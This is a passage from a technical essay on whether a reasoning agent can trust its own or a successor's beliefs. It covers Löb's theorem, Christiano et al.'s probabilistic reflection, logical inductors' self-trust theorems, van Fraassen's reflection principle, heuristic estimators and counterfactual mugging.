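The margin in step 2 does more than avoid Löb's theorem. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that exact introspection leads to a contradiction even at probability 1, where no probability is lost in inference. Let λ be the sentence "the agent's credence in λ is below 1". Suppose the agent's credence in λ is 1. By exact introspection, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain both that λ is true and that λ is false, which is impossible. Its credence must therefore be below 1. But that is λ itself, so the agent has proved λ and must be certain of it.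 The contradiction arises when the agent reasons from exact introspection as a general principle. The principle might still happen to hold for every sentence in some model.

### A loophole in Tarski's theorem

Armstrong's counterexample works only if some consistent theory can describe its agent's credences, and there might not be one. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because one could then write a sentence that means "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announces a "loophole" that Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found in this theorem by using probabilities in place of truth values.

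*Walkthrough of definability of truth*, a reader's guide to their paper, explains the construction, which adds to the language a symbol for the agent's credence function P. Ideally, whenever a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b for rational numbers a and b, the agent would be certain of this. No P can meet this condition, because of the sentence G, which means "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the agent is certain of this, so P(G) must be 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain of that, so P(G) must be 0.

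Christiano and his co-authors therefore leave out the endpoints:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Suppose P(φ) is exactly 0.3. Then P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(φ) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also to the claim that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001. But the rule never requires P to assign probability 1 to the claim that P(φ) is exactly 0.3.

This is enough to handle a liar-type sentence such as H, which means "P(H) < 0.3". If P(H) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore probability 0 to H. If P(H) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore probability 1 to H. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) must be exactly 0.3. This value causes no contradiction because P leaves its own exact value uncertain, assigning a probability of 30% to P(H) being slightly below 0.3 and 70% to its being 0.3 or slightly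 above.

A logical inductor reaches the same answer gradually, as its prices for a sequence of such sentences converge on the threshold (*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017). The approach in *How to express self-referential probability* leaves some probabilities undetermined, so the agent may be able to say only that a sentence's probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

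To show that some P obeys the rule, Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem:

1. Take all the coherent credence functions on the enlarged language (those that obey the probability laws) that are certain of T. Any mixture of two functions in this set is also in the set.
2. For each function P in the set, list every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". Let f(P) contain all the functions in the set that are certain of everything on the list.
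3. There is always at least one function in f(P), because T makes no claims about the new symbol, so we can interpret it to fit the list. Mixtures of functions in f(P) also belong to f(P).
4. Suppose a sequence of functions approaches P, and we pick one function from f of each. If these picks approach a limit, the limit belongs to f(P). This is where the open intervals matter. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so do the values for all functions close enough to P, whereas a value at an endpoint could slip out.
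5. A generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a P that belongs to its own f(P). This P is certain of an accurate list of statements about itself.

The proof shows that such a function exists but gives no method for computing it.

### What the loophole costs

P can obey the rule in every case without being certain that it does. The *Walkthrough* reports that a contradiction follows if P assigns probability 1 to the general rule. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* considers a natural version of the rule stated in P's own language. It proves that if P is coherent and obeys the original rule, P must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and that this internal version holds. P therefore can't start with a small credence in that claim and become more confident by conditioning. Commenters discussed weaker rules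 that allow a small error, but they didn't settle whether one would work.

The rule has another drawback, which involves non-standard models of arithmetic. These are unintended models of the axioms that contain extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. According to *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, every coherent P that obeys the rule gives all its probability to non-standard models.

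The sentence G shows why. If P(G) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) is 1, and P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is below 1. But by the rule, P also assigns probability 1 to the claims that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on. A number can be below 1 but above all of these only if it differs from 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, and a model with such a number also has infinitely large ones.

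MIRI said the result seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. A reader commenting on *Reflection in probabilistic logic* objected that nobody had shown P to be definable in the language it is about. The language contains a name for P, but the proof constructs P outside that language, and so may still need the separate, richer language it was supposed to make unnecessary. This seems a fair objection to calling P a definition of truth, but it doesn't affect the narrower result that an agent can have accurate beliefs about its own credences.

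Agents that are right about ordinary arithmetic face a related problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers credence functions that give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every arithmetical falsehood. If a formula of arithmetic defined such a function, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. One existing fix requires only the function's credences in empirical sentences to be definable, but then the definable part includes no credences about arithmetic.

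### The button again

The procrastination paradox returns when probability replaces proof. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives the clearest version. Reflective oracles are idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each agent in an endless line presses the button if the oracle assigns a probability below 1 to a later agent pressing it. If the probability is 1, the agent may press or not.

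Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses the button is below 1. Then the probability that an agent after agent 5 presses it is also below 1, so agent 5 presses. But then the probability we assumed was below 1 is 1, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so the oracle must always answer that someone will press the button. No agent then has to press it, and the oracle remains consistent even if nobody ever does.

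Christiano's logic also fails the test, although the proof is somewhat different. This is less surprising given non-standard models, in which "Someone presses the button" can be true because the press happens on an infinitely late day, after every day the agents will reach. Such models also arise with proofs. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Armstrong that if each theory in an infinite chain proves the next is sound, all of them have only non-standard models.

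Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to goals that give little weight to the distant future, which might allow a proof that agents using reflective oracles act well.

### Why short proofs don't help

Real agents can't search through proofs of unlimited length, but checking every proof within a limit would not remove the obstacle or the need for probabilities. Suppose the successor at the reservoir considers only proofs of at most k symbols. For a particular k, the agent could list every string of up to k symbols and check that none of them proves that shutting the gates in a storm is safe. But the number of strings grows exponentially with k, so the agent would need far more computing power than its successor. Each successor in the chain would again be weaker than its parent.

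A short argument covering every large k would avoid the list. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. Roughly, let Pₖ be a statement that depends on k, and let the limit on proof length grow fast enough with k. If T proves that, for all large k, Pₖ is true whenever it has a proof within the limit, then T proves Pₖ for all large k. So unless the agent could prove that shutting the gates is safe, it could not have a general proof that its successor's short proofs of "shutting the gates is safe" are reliable.

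The same theorem shows that programs can cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Consider a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself and k is large, both cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This is because a short enough proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and the bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalized a theory of such programs in Lean 4, software that checks proofs, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

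We don't yet know how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses the open problem of how many symbols T needs to prove P, given that T has a k-symbol proof that P is true if provable. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show whether the programs could find the proof in practice.

### Cooperation without introspection

Agents with credences can cooperate in a similar way, even though Löb's theorem fails for them. The reason is a result known as Payor's lemma, after the researcher James Payor. The original version is about proofs, but it also works if we read □P as "every agent's credence in P is at least 90%":

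> If T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P.

The proof is shorter than Löb's:

1. P implies □P → P, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
2. Coherent agents never have less credence in a claim than in something that implies it. So □P implies □(□P → P).
3. By assumption, □(□P → P) implies P. Together with step 2, this shows that □P implies P.
4. T has now proved □P → P, so every agent's credence in it is at least 90%. In other words, □(□P → P) holds.
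5. By the assumption again, P is true.

The agents need to know that they are confident of T's theorems and that their credences respect implication. But no step combines two uncertain premises, so no confidence is lost, and no step requires an agent to be confident about its own confidence.

Let P be the claim that everyone cooperates. Suppose each agent cooperates if it is at least 90% confident that "if we are all at least 90% confident of cooperation, we will all cooperate". Then the assumption of the lemma holds, so everyone cooperates. This works because the agents' confidence leads them to make P true. The same argument doesn't work for the reservoir, because whether a gate setting is safe doesn't depend on anyone's confidence.

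*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) removes introspection from logics of all-or-nothing belief. In the standard logic of belief, agents never believe contradictions, and whenever they believe something, they also believe that they believe it (introspection). Once such agents can consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to their beliefs, and because they believe that they don't believe any contradiction, it follows that they believe one.

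Ahrenbach's agents may believe a claim only if their beliefs don't rule out that they know it. In a weaker version of the logic, they may believe it only if their knowledge doesn't rule this out. Both logics allow agents to have consistent beliefs and to accept the general principle that whatever they know is true. Neither allows introspection, in which agents who believe a claim infer that they believe it. Agents also can't assume that all their beliefs are knowledge, because this would bring introspection back.

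But these logics seem to allow too much self-trust about knowledge. Let λ be the sentence "I don't know λ". If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know λ. This is what λ means, so the agent has proved λ. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that agents know whatever they can prove, so the agent also knows λ, which is a contradiction. This is the paradox of the knower, and it doesn't require introspection. Ahrenbach's safety proof shows only that Löb's theorem can't be derived, which doesn't rule out this contradiction. The argument doesn't apply to the rules for belief because they don't include the principle that whatever an agent believes is true.

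### Permission without a reason

Suppose the agent at the reservoir and its successor both use the same P, which obeys Christiano et al.'s rule. The agent gives a credence of 0 to the claim that shutting every gate in a storm is safe, and it knows its own credences to arbitrary precision. It can therefore be certain that its successor's credence in the claim is below 1%. A proof-based agent could not rule out that its successor would prove the same claim.

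However, the agent can be this sure only because its successor's credences are the same as its own. A coherent P is already certain of every theorem of T, so a faster successor that uses it has no theorems left to discover and can't outthink the agent. No program can compute such a P. The announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, therefore cautions that the Löbian obstacle isn't resolved until there is a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

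A successor with limited time will have credences that differ from the agent's, and coherence barely constrains what the agent should think of them. When its successor is 99% confident that some settings are safe, one agent might expect such settings to be safe 99% of the time, and another only half the time. Both agents can be coherent and know their own credences to any precision, and Löb's theorem rules out neither opinion. To decide between them, we would need evidence about the successor, or a theorem that connects its credences to the truth.

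## Can a learner trust its own future beliefs?

The successor an agent knows best is usually its own future self. Suppose the agent at the reservoir learns that tomorrow, after more thought, it will be 99% confident that a certain gate setting is safe. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that it should then be 99% confident today. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, his reflection principle is:

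> P₀(q | P₁(q) = x) = x

P₀ stands for the agent's present credences, P₁ for its credences at a later time, and the vertical bar for "given that". The agent's present credence in a claim, given that its later credence in that claim will be x, should be x.

An agent rarely knows what it will believe, but the principle still constrains it. Suppose it thinks its credence in q will be either 30% or 70%, with equal probability. The principle requires its present credence to be 30% given the first outcome and 70% given the second, which averages to 50%. So its credence today equals the credence it expects to have. *Partial belief and expert testimony* states the principle as this weaker condition. An agent that meets the condition may be sure that its credence will change, but the average change it expects is zero.

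### A bookie who comes back tomorrow

Van Fraassen argued that a bookie can take money from anyone who breaks the rule. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its credence in q will be 80% tomorrow. Given that this happens, however, it now puts q at only 20%. The bookie offers three deals, and the agent considers each one fair when it accepts:

- Today, the agent sells the bookie a ticket for 20 cents that pays a dollar if q is true. They will cancel the sale if the agent's credence tomorrow is not 80%.
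- Today, the agent also bets 30 cents at even odds that its credence tomorrow will be 80%.
- Tomorrow, if its credence is 80%, the agent buys the ticket back for 80 cents.

If its credence does become 80%, the agent loses 60 cents on the ticket and wins 30 cents on the bet. If not, the sale is cancelled and the agent loses the bet. The agent ends up 30 cents poorer either way.

Despite this argument, most philosophers find the principle implausible, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Sometimes we have good reason to distrust our future selves. If you know that someone will drug you tonight and that you will wake up sure you can fly, you shouldn't be sure of it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens would entrance him. Forgetting also makes future beliefs less reliable. You know what you had for lunch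 today, and you shouldn't doubt it now just because your credence in the right answer may be only 5% in a year.

The bookie can profit from you in these cases too, but the sensible response is to keep your future self from betting with him, not to start believing that you can fly.

Distrusting one's present credences is harder. A doctor makes a diagnosis, and a colleague then points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should probably become less confident. But if her credences are coherent and she knows exactly what they are, she automatically satisfies the version of the principle in which both credences are her current ones. She can't stay at 90% while thinking 90% is too high, so she has to lower her credence until she no longer thinks it is too high.

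### Changing one's mind by evidence or by thought

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. An agent conditionalizes on e when it sets its new credence in q to its previous credence in q given e. The restricted principle follows from the laws of probability and a few idealizing assumptions. Suppose the agent will receive exactly one of several possible reports, all of them reliable. If it learns only that its credence in q tomorrow will be 80%, it can infer that the report will be one of those that make q 80% likely. Its credence in q given that one of these reports arrives is an average of its credences given each report, which are all 80%, so it is also 80%.

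Drugs and forgetting can change an agent's credences without conditionalizing, so the restricted principle doesn't apply to those cases. No agent can be completely certain of avoiding them, but Briggs shows that an agent who is nearly certain of conditionalizing should come close to obeying the original principle.

Briggs also argues that the bookie's profits can reveal either incoherence or only self-doubt, which is less blameworthy and may be quite reasonable. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that Briggs's test for telling them apart is too strict about coherence and counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. This objection would weaken the Dutch book defence of conditionalizing, but the drugged agent would still have good reason for its doubts.

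For logical uncertainty, the restriction leaves out the most important case, an agent that can learn by calculating. Such an agent isn't coherent, because it isn't yet certain of every theorem, and finishing a calculation isn't the same as conditionalizing on a new observation. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if someone knows tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, the laws of probability require them to believe it already. That requirement doesn't apply when they will change their mind by thinking instead of by seeing new evidence.

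### Deferring to an expert who is unsure of itself

Even coherent agents face another difficulty. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) study deference to "experts", which can be other people, the evidence, or one's own later credences. They call an expert modest if it is uncertain of its own credences. An agent that can form sentences about its own credences needs a margin of error when it introspects, so its future self will be modest.

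In its general form, the reflection principle requires an agent to adopt an expert's whole set of credences, conditional on the expert having that set. This is impossible if the expert is modest, meaning uncertain what its own credences are, because the agent is then conditionally certain of something the expert is uncertain about.

Many philosophers have responded with a principle called New Reflection, which requires the agent to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning what its own credences were. This principle is too weak. Suppose a coin has landed, the agent gives heads and tails 50% each, and the expert is 80% confident of whichever outcome did not occur. Anyone who let this expert place their bets would lose every time. But the agent still satisfies New Reflection. If it learned that the expert was 80% confident of tails, it would conclude that the coin landed heads,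 and the expert would conclude the same if it learned its own credence.

The weaker form of van Fraassen's principle doesn't rule out this anti-expert either. The agent expects the anti-expert's credence in heads to be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%, the same as the agent's own. So an agent can expect no change in its beliefs on average and still think that they will move away from the truth.

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition they call Total Trust. Let E₀(X) be the agent's estimate of a quantity X, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and let E₁(X) be the expert's. For every X and every number t:

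> E₀(X | E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Given that the expert's estimate is at least t, the agent's estimate should be at least t. It follows that, given that the expert's estimate is at most t, the agent's should be at most t. The anti-expert fails this test because the agent's credence in heads is 0, given that the anti-expert's credence in heads is at least 80%.

A modest expert can satisfy Total Trust. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that a coin landed heads. The expert is 90% confident of heads if the coin landed heads, and 80% confident of tails if it landed tails. The agent has good reason to defer, since the expert is closer to the truth in both cases. But the agent expects the expert's credence in heads to be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. Total Trust therefore doesn't require the agent's credence to equal the one it expects the expert to have.

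The condition has to cover quantities, not just claims that are true or false. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, an agent assigns probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27% to three possibilities. The expert's credences in them are 45%, 10% and 45% if the first possibility is true, 15%, 70% and 15% if the second is, and 30%, 10% and 60% if the third is. The agent is confident in any claim about these possibilities, given that the expert is confident in it. But suppose a gamble wins $29 in the first case and loses $3 in the second or $13 in the third. The expert would accept it in all three cases, while the agent expects it to lose 26 cents.

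This example matters because an agent satisfies Total Trust exactly when, for any fixed set of options, it expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by picking an option itself. Total Trust also preserves part of van Fraassen's argument. A bookie can guarantee a profit by offering one set of options before the change in credences and another after it if and only if the agent lacks Total Trust towards its future self. A bookie who adjusts the price of a ticket to the agent's later credence can still guarantee a profit from some agents who satisfy Total Trust, but Dorst and colleagues are inclined to doubt that this shows these agents are irrational.

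If we trust an expert only on some questions, it can deserve trust without deserving reflection, even if it knows its own credences perfectly. The essay *local trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is sometimes 75% and sometimes 100% confident of rain. If you learn that she is at least 75% confident, you become 75% confident. If you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, you become only 70% confident, because you think she overestimates a little. You would still rather bet with her credences than with your initial ones, though you would do even better by correcting hers. For a single question, the downward condition (on learning that her credence is at most some value) no longer follows from the upward one (on learning that it is at least some value), so the essay requires both.

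### What a logical inductor knows about itself

These principles describe how an agent should regard its future beliefs, but they don't show that a learner can come to regard them that way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor, whose prices no fast trader can exploit without limit, eventually comes close to doing so.

Let Pₙ(φ) be the inductor's price for the sentence φ on day n. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as the output of a program, the inductor's estimate Eₙ(X) is the average of its day-n prices for the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorems are about sequences with one sentence φₙ or one quantity Xₙ for each day, where a program can write down the item for day n in time polynomial in n.

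The introspection theorem concerns the inductor's knowledge of its current prices. Choose a lower bound aₙ, an upper bound bₙ and a margin δₙ that shrinks to zero. There is then an error εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

> If aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ.
>
> If Pₙ(φₙ) ≤ aₙ − δₙ or Pₙ(φₙ) ≥ bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 70 and 80 cents and the margin has shrunk to 1 cent. If φₙ costs 75 cents, the sentence "φₙ costs between 70 and 80 cents today" costs nearly a dollar. If φₙ costs 60 cents, that sentence costs almost nothing. If φₙ costs 70.5 cents, the theorem allows that sentence to have any price that day. The rule for Christiano's credence function also leaves out the endpoints, but the function satisfies its rule from the start, while the inductor has to learn the pattern and may get it wrong for a long time.

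A related theorem, Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₙ(φₙ)"), concerns a single number instead of a range. It means that the inductor's estimate of its own current price is approximately right. Its estimates of its own estimates are also approximately right: Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₙ(Xₙ)").

### What it expects to believe later

Garrabrant and colleagues compare today's beliefs with later ones using a deferral function f, which assigns to each day n a later day f(n), such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). This requirement ensures that a trader that buys on day n and sells on day f(n) has enough computing time by day f(n) to detect that the day has arrived. The later day can therefore be extremely distant.

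If we write m for f(n), the theorem they call "expected future expectations" is:

> Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)")

In words, the inductor's estimate today is about equal to the estimate it expects to have on day m. Applied to the truth of a sentence, this becomes "no expected net update":

> Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)")

This is the weaker form of van Fraassen's principle. A trade shows why it should hold. Suppose φₙ costs 40 cents today, but the inductor's expected price for day m is 60 cents. A trader can buy φₙ for 40 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a contract that pays whatever φₙ costs on day m. On day m, the trader sells φₙ at the current price and uses the proceeds to pay what it owes on the contract, so it makes 20 cents whatever the price is. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this forever, so the gaps must shrink to zero.

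As the anti-expert showed, this isn't enough for trust. A stronger theorem, "no expected net update under conditionals", adds a weight w between 0 and 1, which can be any continuous function of the inductor's prices up to day m that a program can write down quickly:

> Eₙ("Xₙ · w") ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) · w")

The weight selects some of the inductor's possible future beliefs. Suppose the inductor's future self were an anti-expert about φₙ, setting a price of 20 cents if φₙ is true and 80 cents if it is false, and that φₙ is equally likely to be true or false. Let w be 1 if the future price is 80 cents and 0 if it is 20 cents. The left side is 0, because φₙ is false whenever w is 1. The right side is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In the long run, then, a logical inductor can't expect its future self to be an anti-expert of this kind.

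A special case is the self-trust theorem. It uses a smoothed indicator, Ind(x > p), as a continuous substitute for a yes-or-no condition. The indicator is 0 if x is at most p, rises in a straight line as x goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 above that. With ≳ meaning "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero", and with the truth of φₙ counted as 1 or 0, the theorem is:

> Eₙ("φₙ · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)") ≳ pₙ · Eₙ("Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)")

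Dividing by the estimate on the right gives a more familiar statement. If the inductor conditions on later being more than 95% confident of φₙ, it now gives φₙ a probability of at least about 95%, even if it otherwise currently thinks φₙ is unlikely.

### A sentence about its own future price

The theorem would be false without smoothing. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), my credence in this sentence will be below one half". φₙ is false if the inductor's credence on that day is exactly 50%, and true if it is 49.99%. Given the exact future credence, the inductor's current credence in φₙ should therefore be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The reflection principle would instead require 50% and 49.99%.

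Before day m, the inductor doesn't know the exact price φₙ will have that day. It learns that prices for such sentences end up extremely close to 50 cents, so its price for φₙ today is also about 50 cents. Suppose we replace the smoothed indicator with the sharp condition "the price on day m is at least 50 cents". The left side of the self-trust theorem is then 0, because φₙ can't be true when this condition holds. The condition is the negation of φₙ, so its price is also about 50 cents. The right side is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the theorem would require 0 to be at least 0.25.

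With the smoothed indicator, the left side is still 0, but the right side also shrinks to 0. For example, if δ is 0.01 and the price on day m is 0.50001, the price is above one half by only a thousandth of δ, so the indicator is 0.001 instead of 1. As n grows, the future price gets so close to one half that the expected value of the indicator goes to 0, even if δ is shrinking too.

The inductor can thus distrust its future beliefs where distrust makes sense. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor's credence in φₙ is very low given that its future credence in φₙ will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 given that its future credence will be extremely close to 0.5.

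Total Trust would fail on this sentence too. Let q be the claim that the expert's credence in q is below one half. Given that the expert's credence in q is at least one half, q is false, but Total Trust requires the agent's credence in q to be at least one half. The agent can avoid this only by being certain that the expert's credence will be below one half, and so certain of q. But Total Trust also requires that, given that the expert's credence is at most some number below one half, the agent's credence is at most that number, and an agent certain of q violates this. The anti-expert's coin is an example, since "heads" is true exactly when that expert's credence in heads is below one half.

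Apart from the smoothing, the self-trust theorem has the form of Total Trust for a single claim. The theorem with weights extends it to quantities. If w is the smoothed indicator for Eₘ(Xₙ) > t, then Eₘ(Xₙ) is above t whenever w is positive, so the inductor's estimate of Xₙ, weighted by w, is at least about t times the expected weight. We can also choose a w that is positive only when the future estimate falls in a narrow range, and the inductor's present estimate, given that it does, falls in about the same range. So the result is closer to the reflection principle than to Total Trust, which would allow someone to correct an expert like Alice. A logical inductor doesn't expect such corrections to its later prices to be worth making, unless they depend on distinctions too fine for a fast trader to draw.

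### How much the theorems promise

Like a logical inductor's other guarantees, these theorems concern only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. It could therefore have absurd prices and no self-trust for a million days and still meet the definition.

There is no computable bound on how long the prices of theorems in general take to approach a dollar. Suppose we could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price must stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price against these deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, we will find a proof. If it isn't, its price stays a fixed distance below a dollar in the long run, so it eventually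 misses a deadline. No program can decide in general what is a theorem, so no program can compute such deadlines. This argument doesn't directly rule out a rate for self-trust, but the theorems about self-trust don't give one.

They also apply only to sequences that a program can generate quickly. An agent's most important questions may come from a complicated world in an order that no fast program could reproduce. If a question comes up only once, the agent can't tell whether the errors are already small enough to ignore.

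The self-trust theorem may also give no useful bound on conditional beliefs when the condition is unlikely. It bounds the error before dividing by the expected value of the indicator. If that value also shrinks to zero, the error may be large in comparison. For example, the reservoir agent may consider it extremely unlikely that it will ever be 99% confident that shutting the gates is safe. The theorem then doesn't determine how the agent should react to learning that it will be that confident.

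An inductor's trust in its future beliefs doesn't make them accurate, but other theorems connect its prices to the truth. If a fast program can compute each answer before the inductor has to price the next question, the average difference between the prices and the truth goes to zero. Without such feedback, even a good reasoner can appear badly calibrated for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a block are true or all are false, depending on whether a digit of π too far out to calculate is even. If nothing better is available, 50% is the right price, but a reasoner that gives it every time will look badly calibrated after a billion true sentences in a row.

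Finally, the later prices have to come from the same inductor. The trade that enforces "no expected net update" works because the trader can sell φₙ on day m at the price its contract refers to. It can't do this with another learner's prices. "Pₘ(φₙ)" refers to the output of a particular program on day m, not to the output of whatever the agent's hardware is running by then. If someone tampers with the agent before then, the theorems still apply to the price the original program would have set. So they exclude cases of drugs and forgetting by definition, much as Briggs's restriction does, and don't answer the objections based on those cases.

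### Estimates that can't predict their own errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, look for a similar property that would hold from the start. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate of Y's value, G(Y | Π). The arguments don't need to be proofs. For example, numbers near e to the power of a billion have about a one-in-a-billion chance of being prime, so a stretch of a trillion of them should contain about a thousand primes. The estimator only combines the arguments it receives and doesn't look for new ones, somewhat as a proof checker checks proofs that others have found.

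Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any of the digits are known, each has an expected value of 4.5, so a good estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct answer.

Before seeing any of these proofs, the estimator shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move its estimate. The property of iterated estimation expresses this. If Π′ is part of the larger set of arguments Π, then:

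> G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The learner's present estimate equals its estimate of what it would estimate after considering more arguments. This corresponds to "expected future expectations" for a logical inductor, with more arguments in place of more time.

A second property, error orthogonality, requires that no estimate based on arguments in Π help to predict the error in G(Y | Π). If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then for any other expression X:

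> G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

Suppose X is the first digit, and an estimator has seen the proof of the digit's value but still estimates the sum at 90. If the digit is 9, then 90 is probably 4.5 too low, and if it is 0, then 90 is probably 4.5 too high. These errors are predictable, so the estimator should have corrected for them. An estimator that hasn't seen the proof makes no such mistake, which is why Π₁ has to be part of Π. The theorem with weights can be rearranged into the same form, Eₙ("(Xₙ − Eₘ(Xₙ)) · w") ≈ 0.

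These properties are hard to use as a guide to building an estimator. For example, G could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing when it is estimating its own future output and returning its present estimate. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how G estimates things in general. A logical inductor meets that standard, because its self-trust follows from the same condition on traders as its beliefs about π. But it learns by giving more weight to methods that have predicted well, whereas a heuristic estimator should respond to the content of the arguments.

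The other difficulty is that even the simplest case of either property uses an expression that contains G's own code. Unless we know that code, we learn little about what G should output for an ordinary sum or product.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't involve self-reference. It requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a known distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They applied it to two kinds of problem. One was to estimate the expected product of several correlated, normally distributed variables. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for this is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. They also conjectured that no fast estimator of any form would be accurate, although approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions.

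The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, a number defined like the determinant but with every term added. Ordinary linear regression on three simple predictors gives an estimator that passes the accuracy test. But its estimate is sometimes negative for a matrix whose entries are all positive, when the permanent is obviously positive too. A more natural estimator built from the same predictors avoids this mistake but fails the test. They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed, and left open whether any formal version of the principle matches our intuitions about good estimates.

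## Does trusting a future self's beliefs justify trusting its decisions?

An agent may be sure that its future self will have better beliefs than it has now and still want to restrict that self's choices. One possible reason is that it expects its aims to change, as Ulysses did when he had his crew bind him to the mast. But an agent whose aims never change can also have a reason to restrict its future choices.

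### A coin that has already landed

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, an honest being who predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

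Before the flip, an agent that would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while one that would refuse expects to gain $0. If the coin lands heads, the agent sees this and is rightly certain of it. It can no longer win the $100 and would only lose $10 by paying, so an agent that picks the best action given its current beliefs will refuse. Its earlier self would accept those beliefs but would still have changed it so that it pays.

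This is consistent with the result that an agent with Total Trust in an expert's estimates expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose. That result is about fixed options, such as a bet on rain that pays the same no matter who chooses it or why. It doesn't cover the mugging, where the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads.

The two best-known decision theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), both recommend refusing. CDT picks the action with the best expected effects, and EDT picks the action that would be the best news. Agents that follow either theory have similar trouble with threats. Such an agent might threaten a punishment that would also harm itself, to deter someone from breaking a contract. Once the contract is broken, punishing would only make the agent worse off, so both theories recommend against it. Anyone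 who foresees this will ignore the threat.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered its situation in advance. It evaluates actions with its prior, without first updating on what it has seen, so it pays Omega. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* adds that such agents also resist simple forms of blackmail.

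### Is refusing a mistake?

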